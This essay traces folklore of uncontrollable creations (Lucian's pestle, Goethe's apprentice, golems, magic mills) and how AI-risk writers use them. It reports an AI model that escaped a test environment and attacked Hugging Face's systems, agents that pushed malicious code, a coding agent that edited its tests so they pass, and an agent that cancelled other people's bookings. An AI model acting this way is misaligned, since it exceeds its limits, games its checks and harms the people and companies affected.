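# The sorcerer's apprentice, the golem and other stories of runaway creations in writing about AI risk

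## What are these stories, and why do they appear in writing about AI risk?

In August 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, published *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice*, a commentary on artificial intelligence named after a German poem of 1797. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. The Foundation argued that the poem captures the current state of AI alignment, and cited an AI model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that had got out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company's systems.

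The comparison has a long history. AI risk writing (the books, papers, essays and speeches arguing that AI systems could cause serious harm, including harm their makers cannot stop) has drawn on a small stock of older tales since its early days. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was already using the apprentice as a warning about automatic machines in 1960. In most of the tales somebody gains a power he did not have before, sets it going with a few words or a wish, and finds that he cannot call it off or that he did not want what he got. The ones that come up most often are these:

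- In Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's poem, a sorcerer's pupil sets a broom to carrying bathwater, forgets the word that ends the spell, and makes things worse by splitting the broom with a hatchet.
- In Jewish legend, a rabbi shapes a golem, a servant of clay, brings it to life with sacred letters or a divine name, and has to undo it when it grows too large or runs wild.
- In folk tales from Germany, Norway and elsewhere, somebody who knows how to start a magic pot or mill, but not how to stop it, buries a town in porridge or sinks a ship under salt.
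- Genies and charms grant wishes to the letter. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) a father wishes for two hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death.
- King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and finds that this includes his dinner.
- The student in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) makes a living being, abandons it, and loses his brother, his friend and his bride to it.
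- Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, suggested in 1863 that machines evolve much as animals do and will end as our masters.
- In Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill almost everybody.

These stories are being revived partly because AI companies now sell agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes an instruction in ordinary words and acts on it over many steps, which can include browsing, writing code, sending email and moving money. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes agents as a kind of power that people summon with words, and notes that while software has usually failed by freezing or crashing, agents increasingly fail by carrying on. Folklore has many stories about servants who carry on, but little that resembles a frozen program. In one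 of the paper's cases, an agent got somebody into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

Writers also use the sorcerer's apprentice partly because they can count on most readers knowing the plot. Paul Dukas turned Goethe's poem into an orchestral piece in 1897, and Disney set Mickey Mouse to that music in *Fantasia* in 1940. Harry McCracken, the technology editor of the business magazine Fast Company, used the cartoon in Fast Company Middle East's *With AI, we're all the sorcerer's apprentice*, after reading that AI models under test had tried to get malicious code into other people's software projects. He recognised himself in Mickey, who automates a dull chore, supervises for a while, grows confident and falls asleep. McCracken had been setting coding agents to work at bedtime and checking on them in the morning.

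### Six failures

These tales describe at least six different failures, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another. Yet writers who cite them tend to treat them as a single warning. Raghavan and Schneier, for example, group Midas, the apprentice and the golem of Prague together as genies, creatures that grant a wish exactly as worded.

The apprentice knows the command that starts the process but not the one that stops it. The owner of the runaway mill has the same problem.

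Sometimes someone can stop the creation but does so only after it has done harm. The golem's maker usually knows which letter to rub out to stop it. The attack that the Foundation cited also appears to have been stopped too late. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July.

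Literal fulfilment means getting exactly what one asked for but losing what one wanted. A stop button would not have helped the father in "The Monkey's Paw", because the money he wishes for comes as compensation for his son's death.

Resistance to being stopped is a narrower idea than it sounds. It covers a system that acts to prevent its own interruption because interruption would defeat its goal. Ignoring a command is not enough. (A kettle ignores commands.)

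Self-multiplication means that one thing becomes many. Engineers use the stricter term self-replication for a thing that makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies. Butler's machines come close to self-replication, with human help. The broom doesn't self-replicate, because it becomes two only when struck with a hatchet, and the two do not go on dividing.

Revolt is the failure most people think of first. The made thing comes to have purposes of its own and turns on its makers.

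| Story | What goes wrong | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The apprentice's broom | Missing stop command; multiplication, by the apprentice's own hatchet | The master comes home and gives the command |
| The golem | A stop that comes too late; in some versions a rampage close to revolt | The maker removes the letter or the name |
| The mill or pot | Missing stop command | Somebody who knows the words, or nobody |
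| The genie and the monkey's paw | Literal fulfilment | A last wish, in Jacobs's story |
| King Midas | Literal fulfilment | The god lets him wash the gift away |
| Frankenstein's creature | Revolt; a stop that comes too late | The maker dies, and the creature goes off to die |
| Butler's machines | Self-multiplication; a stop that may come too late | Nothing yet; Butler urges people to destroy all machines at once |
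| Čapek's robots | Revolt | The robots win |

No story shows more than two of the six, though some of the sorting is open to dispute. Raghavan and Schneier would add literal fulfilment to the broom's row, and they have a case. The apprentice's spell calls for water to gush abundantly without setting a quantity, and he gets an abundance. But he also states the purpose, a bath, and says explicitly that he has had enough once the tub is full. From then on the wording of his wish hardly matters, and the water keeps coming because he has forgotten the word that stops the broom.

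Resistance to being stopped appears in none of the rows, so these old tales do not cover all of today's worries about AI. The best-known fictional example is much more recent. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills astronauts who are planning to disconnect it.

The broom does not revolt either, though the apprentice talks as if it did. In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, the frightened boy calls it spiteful, a goblin, a creature from hell that refuses to listen. But the broom only keeps fetching and pouring water, and it does not strike him when he attacks it with the hatchet. When the two halves stand up, he calls them *Knechte*, servants, the same word he used for the broom when he first gave it orders. Disney's animators kept to this. McCracken notes that their brooms have no faces and show no sign of a dark side; they just keep carrying water long after there is any point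 in it. La Nación's *Cómo el poema de la escoba obediente de Goethe de 1797 predijo* goes further and attributes the whole problem to too much obedience. This is half right, because the broom carries out its first order faithfully but ignores every later one.

Whether a creation revolts or merely persists affects who gets the blame. After a *New York Times* article described the attack on Hugging Face as the work of AI bots "going rogue", a scholar of technology law objected, in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, that only humans go rogue. On this view, the phrase makes it sound as if the companies could have done little, when it should surprise nobody that a program without specified limits tries every available route to its goal. The argument is more convincing about who is responsible than about what to do. Raghavan and Schneier say that Midas could not list in advance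 all the restrictions his wish needed, and that nobody who gives tasks to an AI agent can either. If they are right, a company may be entirely to blame for what its agents do and still be unable to specify all their limits in advance.

### Loss of control, alignment and objectives

Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer stop or correct it in time. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used much the same test in its first report, according to a summary in the Hindustan Times, which describes loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The newspaper's own definition is looser and covers any case where a system acts outside its intended rules and becomes hard to steer, including slow drift that nobody is watching closely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley,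 applies the term to the July attack. Whether the attack meets the stricter definition depends on how one interprets "in time", since OpenAI noticed something wrong only when the intrusion at Hugging Face was over.

Control also belongs to a particular person. The apprentice has lost it, but the master evidently has not, since he ends the flood in three short lines. Several writers who borrow the tale doubt that this rescue fits AI. McCracken calls it the one part of the cartoon that he cannot reconcile with AI in 2026, and OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* says there is no adult on hand to step in.

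Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The OpEdNews piece describes it as making sure that AI does what you want it to do, then illustrates it with Mickey's broom, "a magical entity that is easier to start than to stop". That confuses alignment with the ability to stop a system, and a system can have either without the other. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly offered the poem as a picture of alignment, but the apprentice's inability to stop the broom, which drives the plot, is a loss of control. The broom needed stopping at all because of a failure of alignment, since a servant that understood what the water was for would have quit when the tub was full.

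An objective is the quantity or condition that developers build or train a system to bring about. A thermostat's objective is a room temperature; for a model in training it is often a score. The objective people write down can differ from what they intend, and capable systems tend to find the differences. Raghavan and Schneier give the example of a coding agent that, when told to make a program pass its tests, edits the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of an objective or test while defeating its purpose. Raghavan and Schneier want a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. A trained system may also end up pursuing something other than the objective its developers trained it on. Little in the eight stories corresponds to this, because their magic does not involve training.

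### Resemblance, influence and evidence

McCracken concludes that for now we are all sorcerer's apprentices. He could mean that the story resembles the risk, that it has shaped how people think about the risk, or that it is a reason to believe in the risk. Writers on AI often shift between these claims, though each needs a different kind of support.

Anyone can check whether a story resembles an AI system by naming the feature they share. An apprentice who cannot halt a broom has something in common with a company that takes days to notice its agents at work outside. But almost any two things are alike in some respect, so the differences matter too. De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, accepts the comparison with Goethe's poem but argues that the stop word has not been lost. According to one of Anthropic's founders, most AI companies can already shut their systems down,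 but De Backer notes that the people able to do so would lose the most by it. He therefore sees the apprentice as the problem, whereas La Nación's reading of the same poem places the problem in the broom.

Showing that a story influenced what people think about AI takes evidence such as letters, citations, surveys or experiments, and a close resemblance is not enough. De Backer wrote about the apprentice and AI in May 2025, when he worried that the spirits would turn on the men who had summoned them. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, and he credits a year of reading what those men say. He was writing about the same poem both times, so the poem alone doesn't explain the change. McCracken read the news first and thought of Mickey Mouse afterwards. Two writers' accounts of their own thinking are weak evidence, but in both cases the story seems to have illustrated a worry that came from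 somewhere else. For somebody who saw *Fantasia* at the age of six, the story could easily be a source of the worry.

The strongest of the three claims is that a story is evidence for a risk, meaning that it makes the risk more probable than it would otherwise seem. The standard test is whether the observation was more likely to occur if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Goethe would have written the same lines in 1797 whether or not the software of 2026 was going to be hard to stop, so the poem by itself doesn't change the probability, though what the agents did in July does. Raghavan and Schneier lean towards the strong claim when they write that old stories told us how this goes, and that the same warning turns up in every culture. They have a better argument available, which is that kings, generals and chief executives have always given orders and been surprised by the results,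 and the tales record this. Read this way, the tales are evidence about the habits of people who give orders, and only indirectly about machines. Even then there is a selection problem, because orders that work as intended make less interesting stories.

Establishing one of these claims therefore does not establish the others. If a historian showed that *R.U.R.* taught millions of people to fear a robot uprising, that would be evidence of the play's influence, but not of whether any AI system is disposed to revolt.

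## What happens in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, and how has its meaning changed?

The oldest known version of the tale dates from the second century. Lucian of Samosata, a Syrian who wrote satires in Greek, included it in a dialogue known in English as "The Lover of Lies" (*Philopseudes sive incredulus* in A. M. Harmon's 1921 edition), and did not expect anybody to believe it. In the dialogue, a sceptic named Tychiades visits a sick friend, Eucrates, and finds a doctor and several philosophers there, trading stories of marvels. The doctor says he owns a bronze statue of Hippocrates that goes about at night mixing up the medicines. Eucrates says he has seen the goddess Hecate, a hundred metres tall, with dogs bigger than elephants. When Tychiades still won't believe in spirits, Eucrates describes something that happened to him as a young man in Egypt.

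While sailing up the Nile, he met Pancrates, a temple scribe from Memphis who rode on crocodiles and was said to have spent twenty-three years underground learning magic. They became friends, and Pancrates persuaded him to leave his servants behind, saying they would have plenty of people to wait on them. Wherever they stopped, Pancrates dressed a door bar, a broom or a pestle in clothes and said a spell over it, and everyone who saw it mistook it for a man. It drew water, bought food and cooked meals. A second spell turned it back into wood.

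Pancrates shared every secret but this one, so Eucrates stood in a dark place and overheard the first spell, which had only three syllables. The next day, while Pancrates was out on business, Eucrates dressed up the pestle, said the syllables and told it to carry water. When it had filled the jar, he told it to stop and be a pestle again, but it went on carrying water until the house was full. Eucrates cut the pestle in two with an axe, and each half picked up a jar. Pancrates came home and turned both halves back into wood. He was angry and left Eucrates without warning.

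Eucrates never knew the word that would stop the spell, whereas the boy in Goethe's poem has forgotten it. He overheard half of a procedure and took it for the whole. When one of the guests asks whether he can still bring a pestle to life, he answers that he can, but only halfway, because he could start a water-carrier but not stop it, and the house would flood. He isn't ashamed of this and draws no lesson from the episode, which he takes as proof that magic works.

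Tychiades is disgusted. He tells the old men to keep such stories to themselves, at least while Eucrates's two sons are in the room, because the boys will grow up afraid of every sound. He walks out in the middle of the next story. When he repeats all this to a friend, the friend compares the lies to rabies, saying that Tychiades was bitten at Eucrates's house and has now passed the bite on. If Lucian's tale is a warning, it is mostly about telling such stories. To use the pestle as a serious lesson about power, a writer has to take it out of the dialogue first, which is roughly what Goethe did.

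### From two brooms to an army

Goethe kept nearly every event of the plot in his ballad of 1797 and changed much of what surrounds it:

- The sceptic and the other guests are gone. The apprentice speaks for himself, in the present tense, while the water rises, and the master gets only the last six lines.
- A travelling companion, rich enough to have servants of his own, becomes an apprentice, and the secretive stranger becomes his master.
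- The apprentice once knew the word that ends the spell, or thinks he did, and has forgotten it.
- The power belongs to spirits. Lucian mentions only a spell and a pestle, but Goethe's apprentice announces at the start that the old man's spirits shall now do as *he* wants.
- The master neither loses his temper nor leaves. He sends the brooms into the corner and tells them that only he may call them up.

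Goethe's apprentice forgets the word that would stop the broom, which a reader can put down to one boy's carelessness. In Lucian's version, Eucrates never learned the word. His mistake is harder to guard against, because someone who has learned only how to start a thing may have no way of knowing that stopping it must be learned too. Lucian's version is therefore the closer comparison for people building something that nobody yet knows how to stop, though Goethe's is more often quoted.

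Goethe is also less severe on the apprentice than his reputation suggests. For most of the poem, the apprentice blames the broom. Near the end he admits that he did the summoning himself. Germans still quote that line about anyone who has called in help they can't get rid of, often a politician with awkward allies. But the master never blames the apprentice. He addresses his closing speech entirely to the brooms, and Goethe leaves open what happens to the boy afterwards.

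Paul Dukas subtitled his orchestral piece a scherzo after a ballad by Goethe and conducted the first performance in Paris in May 1897. He followed the poem step by step, although an orchestra can't easily show who is to blame. Publishers customarily printed the poem with the score. After the blow of the hatchet, the music almost stops. Then the broom's tune starts again low in the orchestra, and a second instrument soon joins in to represent the second broom, as in the poem.

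The crowd of brooms comes from Disney. The studio acquired the rights to the music in 1937 for a separate Mickey Mouse film, which grew into *Fantasia* (1940). Mickey chops his broom to splinters, and every splinter grows into a new broom with buckets. The new brooms do not split again, but a writer who cites the apprentice as an example of explosive copying is almost certainly remembering the film, because the versions by Lucian and Goethe never have more than two water carriers.

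Disney also settled the question of blame. The sorcerer returns, parts the flood, glares at Mickey and swats him with the broom. Jack Zipes, an American scholar of fairy tales, takes the film's lesson to be that young people must obey their powerful elders, and that if they reach for such knowledge too early they will "bring demons into the world and create chaos". Alan Price, who quotes this in Pelicanist's *A Magical Apprenticeship* (2017), agrees that the moral is very Walt Disney. (The sorcerer, who went to bed and left a magic hat lying about, gets off lightly.)

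### The pupil who wins

Zipes's larger complaint is that the famous version comes from the minor branch of the tale's family. Folklorists classify stories with the Aarne-Thompson-Uther (ATU) index, which numbers each tale type, a plot that many stories share. ATU 325, "The Magician and His Pupil", has no flood. Maria Tatar, a folklorist at Harvard, quotes Zipes's outline of the plot in Harvard Blogs' *Jack Zipes’s THE SORCERER’S APPRENTICE* (2017). A poor father apprentices his son to a magician for a year or three. The son secretly flies home and tells his parents how to recognise him so they can get him out. By then he knows as much magic as his master and can change his shape. The magician comes after him and imprisons him, but he escapes by cunning and the magician chases him. In the version that the Brothers Grimm published in 1819, the chase ends when the master becomes a rooster and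 the pupil becomes a fox and bites off his head.

The flooded house belongs to an offshoot that the catalogue marks 325*, "The Apprentice and the Ghosts". The folklorist Joseph Jacobs printed an English example in *English Fairy Tales* in 1890 as *The Master and His Pupil*, though that title suggests type 325. A learned man in the north country owns a book, chained to a table, that explains how to summon demons and set them to work. One day he goes out without locking it. His servant boy spells out a line, and Beelzebub appears, threatening to strangle the boy unless he gives him a task. The boy can't think of anything else, so he tells him to water a geranium. Beelzebub fetches barrel after barrel and ignores the boy's cries of "enough". The water has reached the boy's chin when the master, who remembered the unlocked book on his journey, runs in and says the words that send the demon home.

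This story is nastier than Goethe's. The boy never wanted water and gives the order only to save his life. The servant is dangerous before it has any work to do, whereas Goethe's broom and Lucian's pestle are harmless until somebody forgets, or never learned, how to stop them. Jacobs observed in his notes that sorcerers' pupils seem to be "generally selected for their stupidity". The master causes the trouble through negligence and ends it after remembering his mistake. Beelzebub remains one demon throughout, so this type of tale doesn't require the servant to multiply, as it does in Lucian, Goethe and Disney.

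Not every version has a rescue, either. In one of the *Jatakas*, the Buddhist stories of the Buddha's former lives, a boastful pupil has learned a spell for raising the dead but not yet the spell that undoes it. He revives a dead tiger, which kills him. Readers who object that no master will come home to save us from our machines could cite this version.

Zipes collected both branches in his anthology *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2017). It groups thirteen tales, including Lucian's and Goethe's, under the humiliated apprentice, and more than twenty, from Ovid onwards, under the rebellious one. According to the publisher's summary, the first group promotes obedience to authority, while the second promotes self-awareness and treats magic as a way to resist people who abuse their power. Price adds that Zipes finds the tradition more conservative in America and more radical in eastern Europe.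 Zipes's *The Master-Slave Dialectic in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice"*, which began as a 2014 lecture to teaching artists in Minneapolis, uses Hegel's account of two minds that struggle for recognition. The loser becomes the winner's slave, but the slave discovers his own independence through his work, while the master comes to depend on him. Price admired the attempt but was not wholly convinced.

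The plots are enough to show that a rebellious branch exists, without Hegel. Its size is harder to judge, since an editor who wants to restore a neglected tradition will naturally include a lot of it. The idea that the humiliated branch teaches obedience fits Disney's version, and it fits Goethe's fairly well, since the apprentice ends by crying out for his lord and master. It hardly fits Lucian's at all. Eucrates has no guardian, and his magician abandons him. Lucian ridicules grey-bearded philosophers with a great reputation for wisdom, and the one character who worries about the young wants to protect them from their elders.

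The other branch, the rebellious tales, can also be applied to AI, an uncomfortable use that Zipes did not have in mind. Commentators on AI usually treat the machine as the broom and its developers as the apprentice. If the machine is the apprentice instead, type 325 becomes a story about a student who learns everything his teacher knows, hides his plans, escapes confinement and kills the teacher. That is closer to what the more worried AI-risk writers fear than a flood caused by a broom. Yet audiences have cheered for the pupil for centuries. One of the rebellious tales in the anthology comes from a 1902 version by Leo Wiener, a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, whose son Norbert drew on the broom story when he wrote about machines.

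### Pots and mills

In his notes to the Beelzebub story, Jacobs also pointed to a Norwegian parallel, "Why the Sea Is Salt", which has no sorcerer or pupil. A poor man gets a hand mill that grinds out whatever its owner asks for, along with instructions for stopping it. His rich brother buys the mill, but the poor brother deliberately withholds the instructions. The rich brother sets it to grind herrings and broth, nearly drowns in them, and has to pay again to have it taken away. Later a sea captain buys the mill to grind salt and hurries off before the owner can change his mind, without asking how to stop it. The mill fills the ship with salt and sinks it, and is still grinding at the bottom of the sea.

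The Grimms' "Sweet Porridge" is gentler. An old woman gives a hungry girl a pot that cooks millet porridge when someone says one phrase and stops when they say another. While the girl is out, her mother says the first phrase and eats her fill, but she doesn't know the second. Porridge fills the kitchen, the house, the next house and the street. When only one house in the town is left without porridge, the girl comes home and stops the pot. Anybody who wants to get back into town has to eat their way through.

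The pot and the mill do what they were made to do, and their stop command works every time somebody uses it. Things go wrong because one person knows how to stop the tool and another ends up with it. In the Norwegian tale the seller even profits from the buyer's ignorance, which has no equivalent in the apprentice's story. Nobody in either tale has trespassed or disobeyed, so the lesson about respecting one's elders gives way to practical advice against taking delivery of a machine before the seller has shown you how to turn it off.

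The Norse mill Grotti doesn't belong with these two, though it often appears beside them because it too ends up under the sea grinding salt. In the thirteenth-century account by the Icelander Snorri Sturluson, Grotti is a pair of millstones too heavy for ordinary people to turn, so King Frodi of Denmark buys two giant women, Fenja and Menja, to do it. He has them grind gold and peace, and allows them hardly any rest. They respond by grinding out an army against him, and a sea-king named Mysing kills Frodi and carries off the mill and the women on his ship. Mysing orders them to grind salt. At midnight they ask whether he has had enough, but he tells them to grind on, and a little later the ship sinks. Either man could have stopped the mill with a sentence, but Frodi drove his slaves to revolt and Mysing was too greedy to stop. Grotti is therefore a better example of an owner who will not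 use the stop command than of one who lacks it.

### What readers took the tale to mean before computers

One line of interpretation takes Goethe's poem to be about art, not machines. Two years after writing it, Goethe worked with Friedrich Schiller on an essay, never finished, about dilettantes, people who practise an art without having mastered it. The dilettante in the essay copies what he admires without learning what he would need to know, and he mistakes his enjoyment of a work for the ability to make one. Bazarkaya and Kalemci (2021), in *Dilettanten, Geisterbeschwörer und die Sorge vor einer Revolution*, argue that the apprentice is exactly this kind of person, since he has memorised the master's words and gestures and believes that he can therefore work magic.

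Bazarkaya and Kalemci rest part of their case on a single word. In the German, the apprentice's spell calls for water to flow *zum Zwecke*, for the purpose, and in his last speech the master says that he alone calls the spirits forth *zu seinem Zwecke*, for his purpose. Richard Stokes's English translation omits the word in both places, so its readers can't notice the echo. Bazarkaya and Kalemci conclude that the apprentice has no real purpose of his own, only the side purpose of getting drunk on his power. The echo and the boasting are certainly there, but the apprentice does have a modest purpose, which is to have a bath. The essay on dilettantes is good evidence of what was on Goethe's mind in 1799, but somewhat weaker evidence of what he meant in 1797.

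In a related reading, Goethe is correcting his younger self. *Medienverbund als Unterrichtsprodukt*, Maiwald and Drummer's study of how primary-school children meet the ballad, compares the apprentice with the hero of Goethe's "Prometheus" of 1774, who defies Zeus and shapes human beings in his own image. In the ballad, written twenty-three years later, the defiant genius has become a cheeky boy with too high an opinion of himself. The evidence for this reading is two poems by Goethe on much the same theme, and his sympathies clearly change between them. Bazarkaya and Kalemci also connect the spirits of the ballad with Emanuel Swedenborg, the Swedish visionary whose accounts of the spirit world Goethe admired. The connection is weak, because the letters they quote show Goethe playing with the idea of seeing through other people's eyes, which nobody does in the ballad.

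In the political reading, the flood stands for the French Revolution. A subordinate seizes power in the master's absence, releases forces he cannot control, makes things worse by violence, and has to beg for the old authority to return. This reading fits Goethe's politics. Literaturwissenschaft Online's *Revolutionsdichtungen* (2011), a set of German university lecture notes, describes him as an early critic of the Revolution at a time when most German intellectuals welcomed it. He defended a society of ranks, and in his writing of the 1790s he often returned to the question of how Germany might avoid a similar upheaval.

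Still, the support for this political reading comes mostly from the poem's historical background. The poem contains no crowd and no grievance. The broom only does what the apprentice ordered, and the apprentice wants to borrow the master's power for a while, not abolish it. The master puts everything right in a moment, which is an odd ending for a writer asking how a country could prevent such disasters. Readers in 1797 might well have thought of the revolution in Paris, but the plot makes complete sense without it.

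The best-known political use of the image is in Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels's *Communist Manifesto* (1848), which compares modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control "the powers of the nether world" that he has called up with his spells. The *Manifesto* does not name Goethe, but it probably alludes to him, because its German word for the sorcerer, *Hexenmeister*, is also Goethe's word for the old master in his first line. In Marx and Engels's version, the master loses control rather than an apprentice, and no one more competent is coming to help. Their remedy is to overthrow bourgeois society.

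As an interpretation of Goethe this is wrong, since his master controls his spirits without effort, but it works well as an adaptation. The powers in the *Manifesto* are the means of production and exchange, including steam engines and factories, and the disaster that Marx and Engels describe is a crisis of overproduction, in which a society suffers because it has made too much. That is closer to the story of the porridge pot than to Goethe's ballad. The passage is also an early use of the sorcerer's story to discuss industrial machinery, more than a century before Norbert Wiener, though Marx and Engels thought that the economy the machines served had escaped control, rather than the machines themselves.

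## Is the golem a story about losing control?

The golem became a story about losing control only after many centuries. Jewish stories about rabbis making an artificial man date back to the Talmud, the compilation of law and legend that Babylonian Jews completed around the sixth century. For about a thousand years, hardly anyone in these stories has trouble controlling what he has made. A golem that grows too strong for its maker appears in a letter printed in 1674. The story of the golem running riot in Prague is more recent than Goethe's ballad, but it is usually the version people mean when they cite the legend as old wisdom about technology.

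### Makers without servants

The Talmud tells the story in a few lines. As translated in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that one of their colleagues must have made him, and says "Return to your dust!" The passage then turns to two other rabbis, who study the Book of Creation together every Sabbath eve and by doing so obtain a calf, which they eat.

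The man Rava made has done nothing wrong, and Zeira, who did not make him, can unmake him with a sentence. The political scientist Charles Rubin points out in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (2013) that nobody explains why Rava sent the man or why Zeira got rid of him, and nobody criticises Rava for the experiment. Rava introduces the story by claiming that righteous people could create a world if they wished, and that only their sins prevent it. He is talking about how close a good man can come to God's power. He doesn't use the word "golem", which occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means something like an embryo or an unformed substance.

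The Book of Creation (*Sefer Yetzirah*) is an obscure work about how God made the world with letters. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in Germany took it as a guide to making a creature of their own, and they were the first to regularly call the result a "golem". Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, described their procedure in an encyclopedia article, now available as Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. The participants shaped a figure out of virgin soil and walked around it as if dancing, reciting combinations of letters with the secret name of God, and the figure came to life. When they walked the other way and recited the same combinations backwards, it sank down lifeless. A thirteenth-century commentary quoted in Sapir (2023) prescribes 221 alphabets for the walk.

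In Lucian's tale, Eucrates gets into trouble because he has overheard only the first half of a procedure. The pietists wrote down both halves, the second being the first in reverse. They also had no task for the golem, and Scholem found no early source in which anyone gets practical benefit from one. In a passage quoted in Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*, he wrote that "the golem, no sooner created, is dissolved again into dust", having served a purpose that was "purely psychic". He read the rite as a mystical exercise whose point was the performer's state of mind. The art historian Emily Bilski, whose view *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* (1997) reports, thinks the pietists also wanted to prove that Jewish masters possessed the highest knowledge. That purpose would not require the golem to do any work either.

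Sapir likens these commentaries to a programmer's manual. The comparison fits in that both demand care, since the recipes include warnings that even small errors can have grave consequences, according to Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*. It doesn't fit their purpose, because a program is written for practical use, whereas in one story the mistake was trying to use the creation. In this twelfth-century retelling of the Talmud's story about the calf, summarised by Scholem, the sages made the animal by contemplation and forgot all they had learned as soon as they wanted to eat it.

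One medieval golem does deliver a warning. Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, retells the story from Scholem. The prophet Jeremiah and his son Sira study the Book of Creation for three years and then make a man, who has the words "The Lord God is truth" on his face and a knife in his hand. The man uses the knife to scrape away the first letter of *emet*, "truth", which leaves *met*, "dead". Jeremiah tears his clothes at the blasphemy. The golem explains that people will now say there is no God in the world apart from these two makers, so they destroy him by writing the alphabet backwards. In Scholem's encyclopedia article, the golem demands his own death rather than resist being stopped. The harm he foresees is to religion, and nobody in the story fears what he might do with the knife.

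### The servant who grew

Golems that did housework came later, in legends that began to circulate among German Jews in the fifteenth century. By the seventeenth, according to the scholar Joseph Delmedigo, everybody was telling them. The most important one concerns Elijah, rabbi of Chełm in Poland, who died in 1583. *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021) traces its outline to a letter by Christoph Arnold, a German poet and a Christian, which the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil printed in 1674.

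Arnold claimed that Jews customarily made a silent man of clay to help in the house after their religious festivals, and brought it to life with an amulet that read *emet*. The golem starts out very small but grows a little every day, until it is stronger than its makers and they begin to fear it. They kill it by removing the first letter. Rabbi Elias let his golem grow so tall that he could no longer easily reach the amulet, and when he tried to put an end to it, it fell over and crushed him. In another telling, the letters are on the golem's forehead, and the rabbi tricks it by telling it to kneel and pull off his boots, then rubs out the first letter. In some versions the falling clay only injures him.

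This comes close to a story about losing control, except that Elijah knows exactly how to stop his golem, and the method works. The golem has not rebelled or misunderstood anything. The trick with the boots succeeds only because the golem obeys his last order as readily as it must have obeyed his first. But Elijah has lost the chance to stop it safely. The growth was slow and visible, and other households dealt with it routinely, but he put it off, perhaps because a golem is most useful shortly before it becomes dangerous. Unlike Goethe's apprentice, he could have saved himself by acting a day earlier.

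Jacob Grimm published the tale in 1808 as a short note in a journal for "hermits", and German Romantic writers took it up from his note. His golem can't speak but "understands fairly well what is said or commanded". Its owners do not let it leave the house, and once the golem has outgrown everybody in the family, they erase the letter out of fear.

Some of the writers who put the legend into print were hostile to Jews. Before Arnold, a convert to Christianity named Samuel Brenz had attributed golems to Jewish sorcery, and in 1714 the Christian orientalist Johann Jakob Schudt presented them as sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". When Rabbi Jacob Emden, one of Elijah's descendants, told the story in the eighteenth century, the golem only slapped its maker. A hostile outsider had a motive to have the maker die, and a descendant had a motive to have him survive, so it is hard to say which ending people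 told first. Emden and his father, also a rabbi, discussed at length a legal question that the family golem raised. They asked whether a golem may count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer, and decided that it may not.

Rubin finds that trouble controlling a golem arises only "very rarely" in the older sources, and not before the early modern period. He relies largely on a survey by Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, who collected dozens of discussions of golems, most of them brief, technical and undramatic. But a tale that is rare in learned books can still be widely told aloud, and the Chełm legend was still as popular as its Prague rival in the nineteenth century, according to the Jewish Museum Berlin. Rubin's finding does rule out the idea that Jewish tradition as a whole warned for centuries against artificial servants. The tradition contains one well-known legend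 on the subject, in several versions, and a much larger literature about letters, souls and law.

### How the golem moved to Prague

Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, often called the Maharal, died in 1609. He was an educational reformer who condemned magic, which makes him an odd choice as a magician. In 2009, four hundred years after his death, an anonymous contributor to a rabbinic journal nevertheless offered six proofs that he had made a golem. One was a line on his tombstone, "It is not possible to relate." The historian Shnayer Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, replied that the full line concerns the impact of Loew's many good deeds, and went through the witnesses who ought to have known about a golem and evidently did not:

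- Loew wrote a great deal and never mentioned making one. Nor did any contemporary in Prague, Jewish or Christian.
- In 1615 Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, answering Brenz's charge of sorcery, wrote that Jews had lost the ability to make golems from clay. In German lands, he added, our golems are "born from the bodies of their mothers".
- A rabbinic scholar from Prague published the first full account of Loew's life in 1745, with no golem in it.
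- In a sermon of 1780 Yedidiah Weil, who was born in Prague and lived there for many years, listed famous golems of the past. He included Elijah's and one by Avigdor Kara, an earlier rabbi of Prague, but none by Loew.
- Saul Berlin, writing in 1784, knew a legend in which Loew brings Prague Castle down from heaven. When he wanted an example of a golem he named a different rabbi.

The earliest firm evidence for Loew's golem dates from 1836, with a possible hint from 1835. Scholem guessed that the legend had passed from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century, but the evidence from Weil and Berlin makes that unlikely. Leiman suggests that it may have passed to Loew from Kara, at a time when few people remembered Kara and publishers were reprinting Loew's works. Storytellers had already credited Loew with the miracle of the descending castle, which they first told about a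 different wonder-worker. Dating the golem legend too late is also a common mistake. Tikvah, for instance, traces the link between Loew and the golem to a book of 1909, more than seventy years after the earliest firm evidence.

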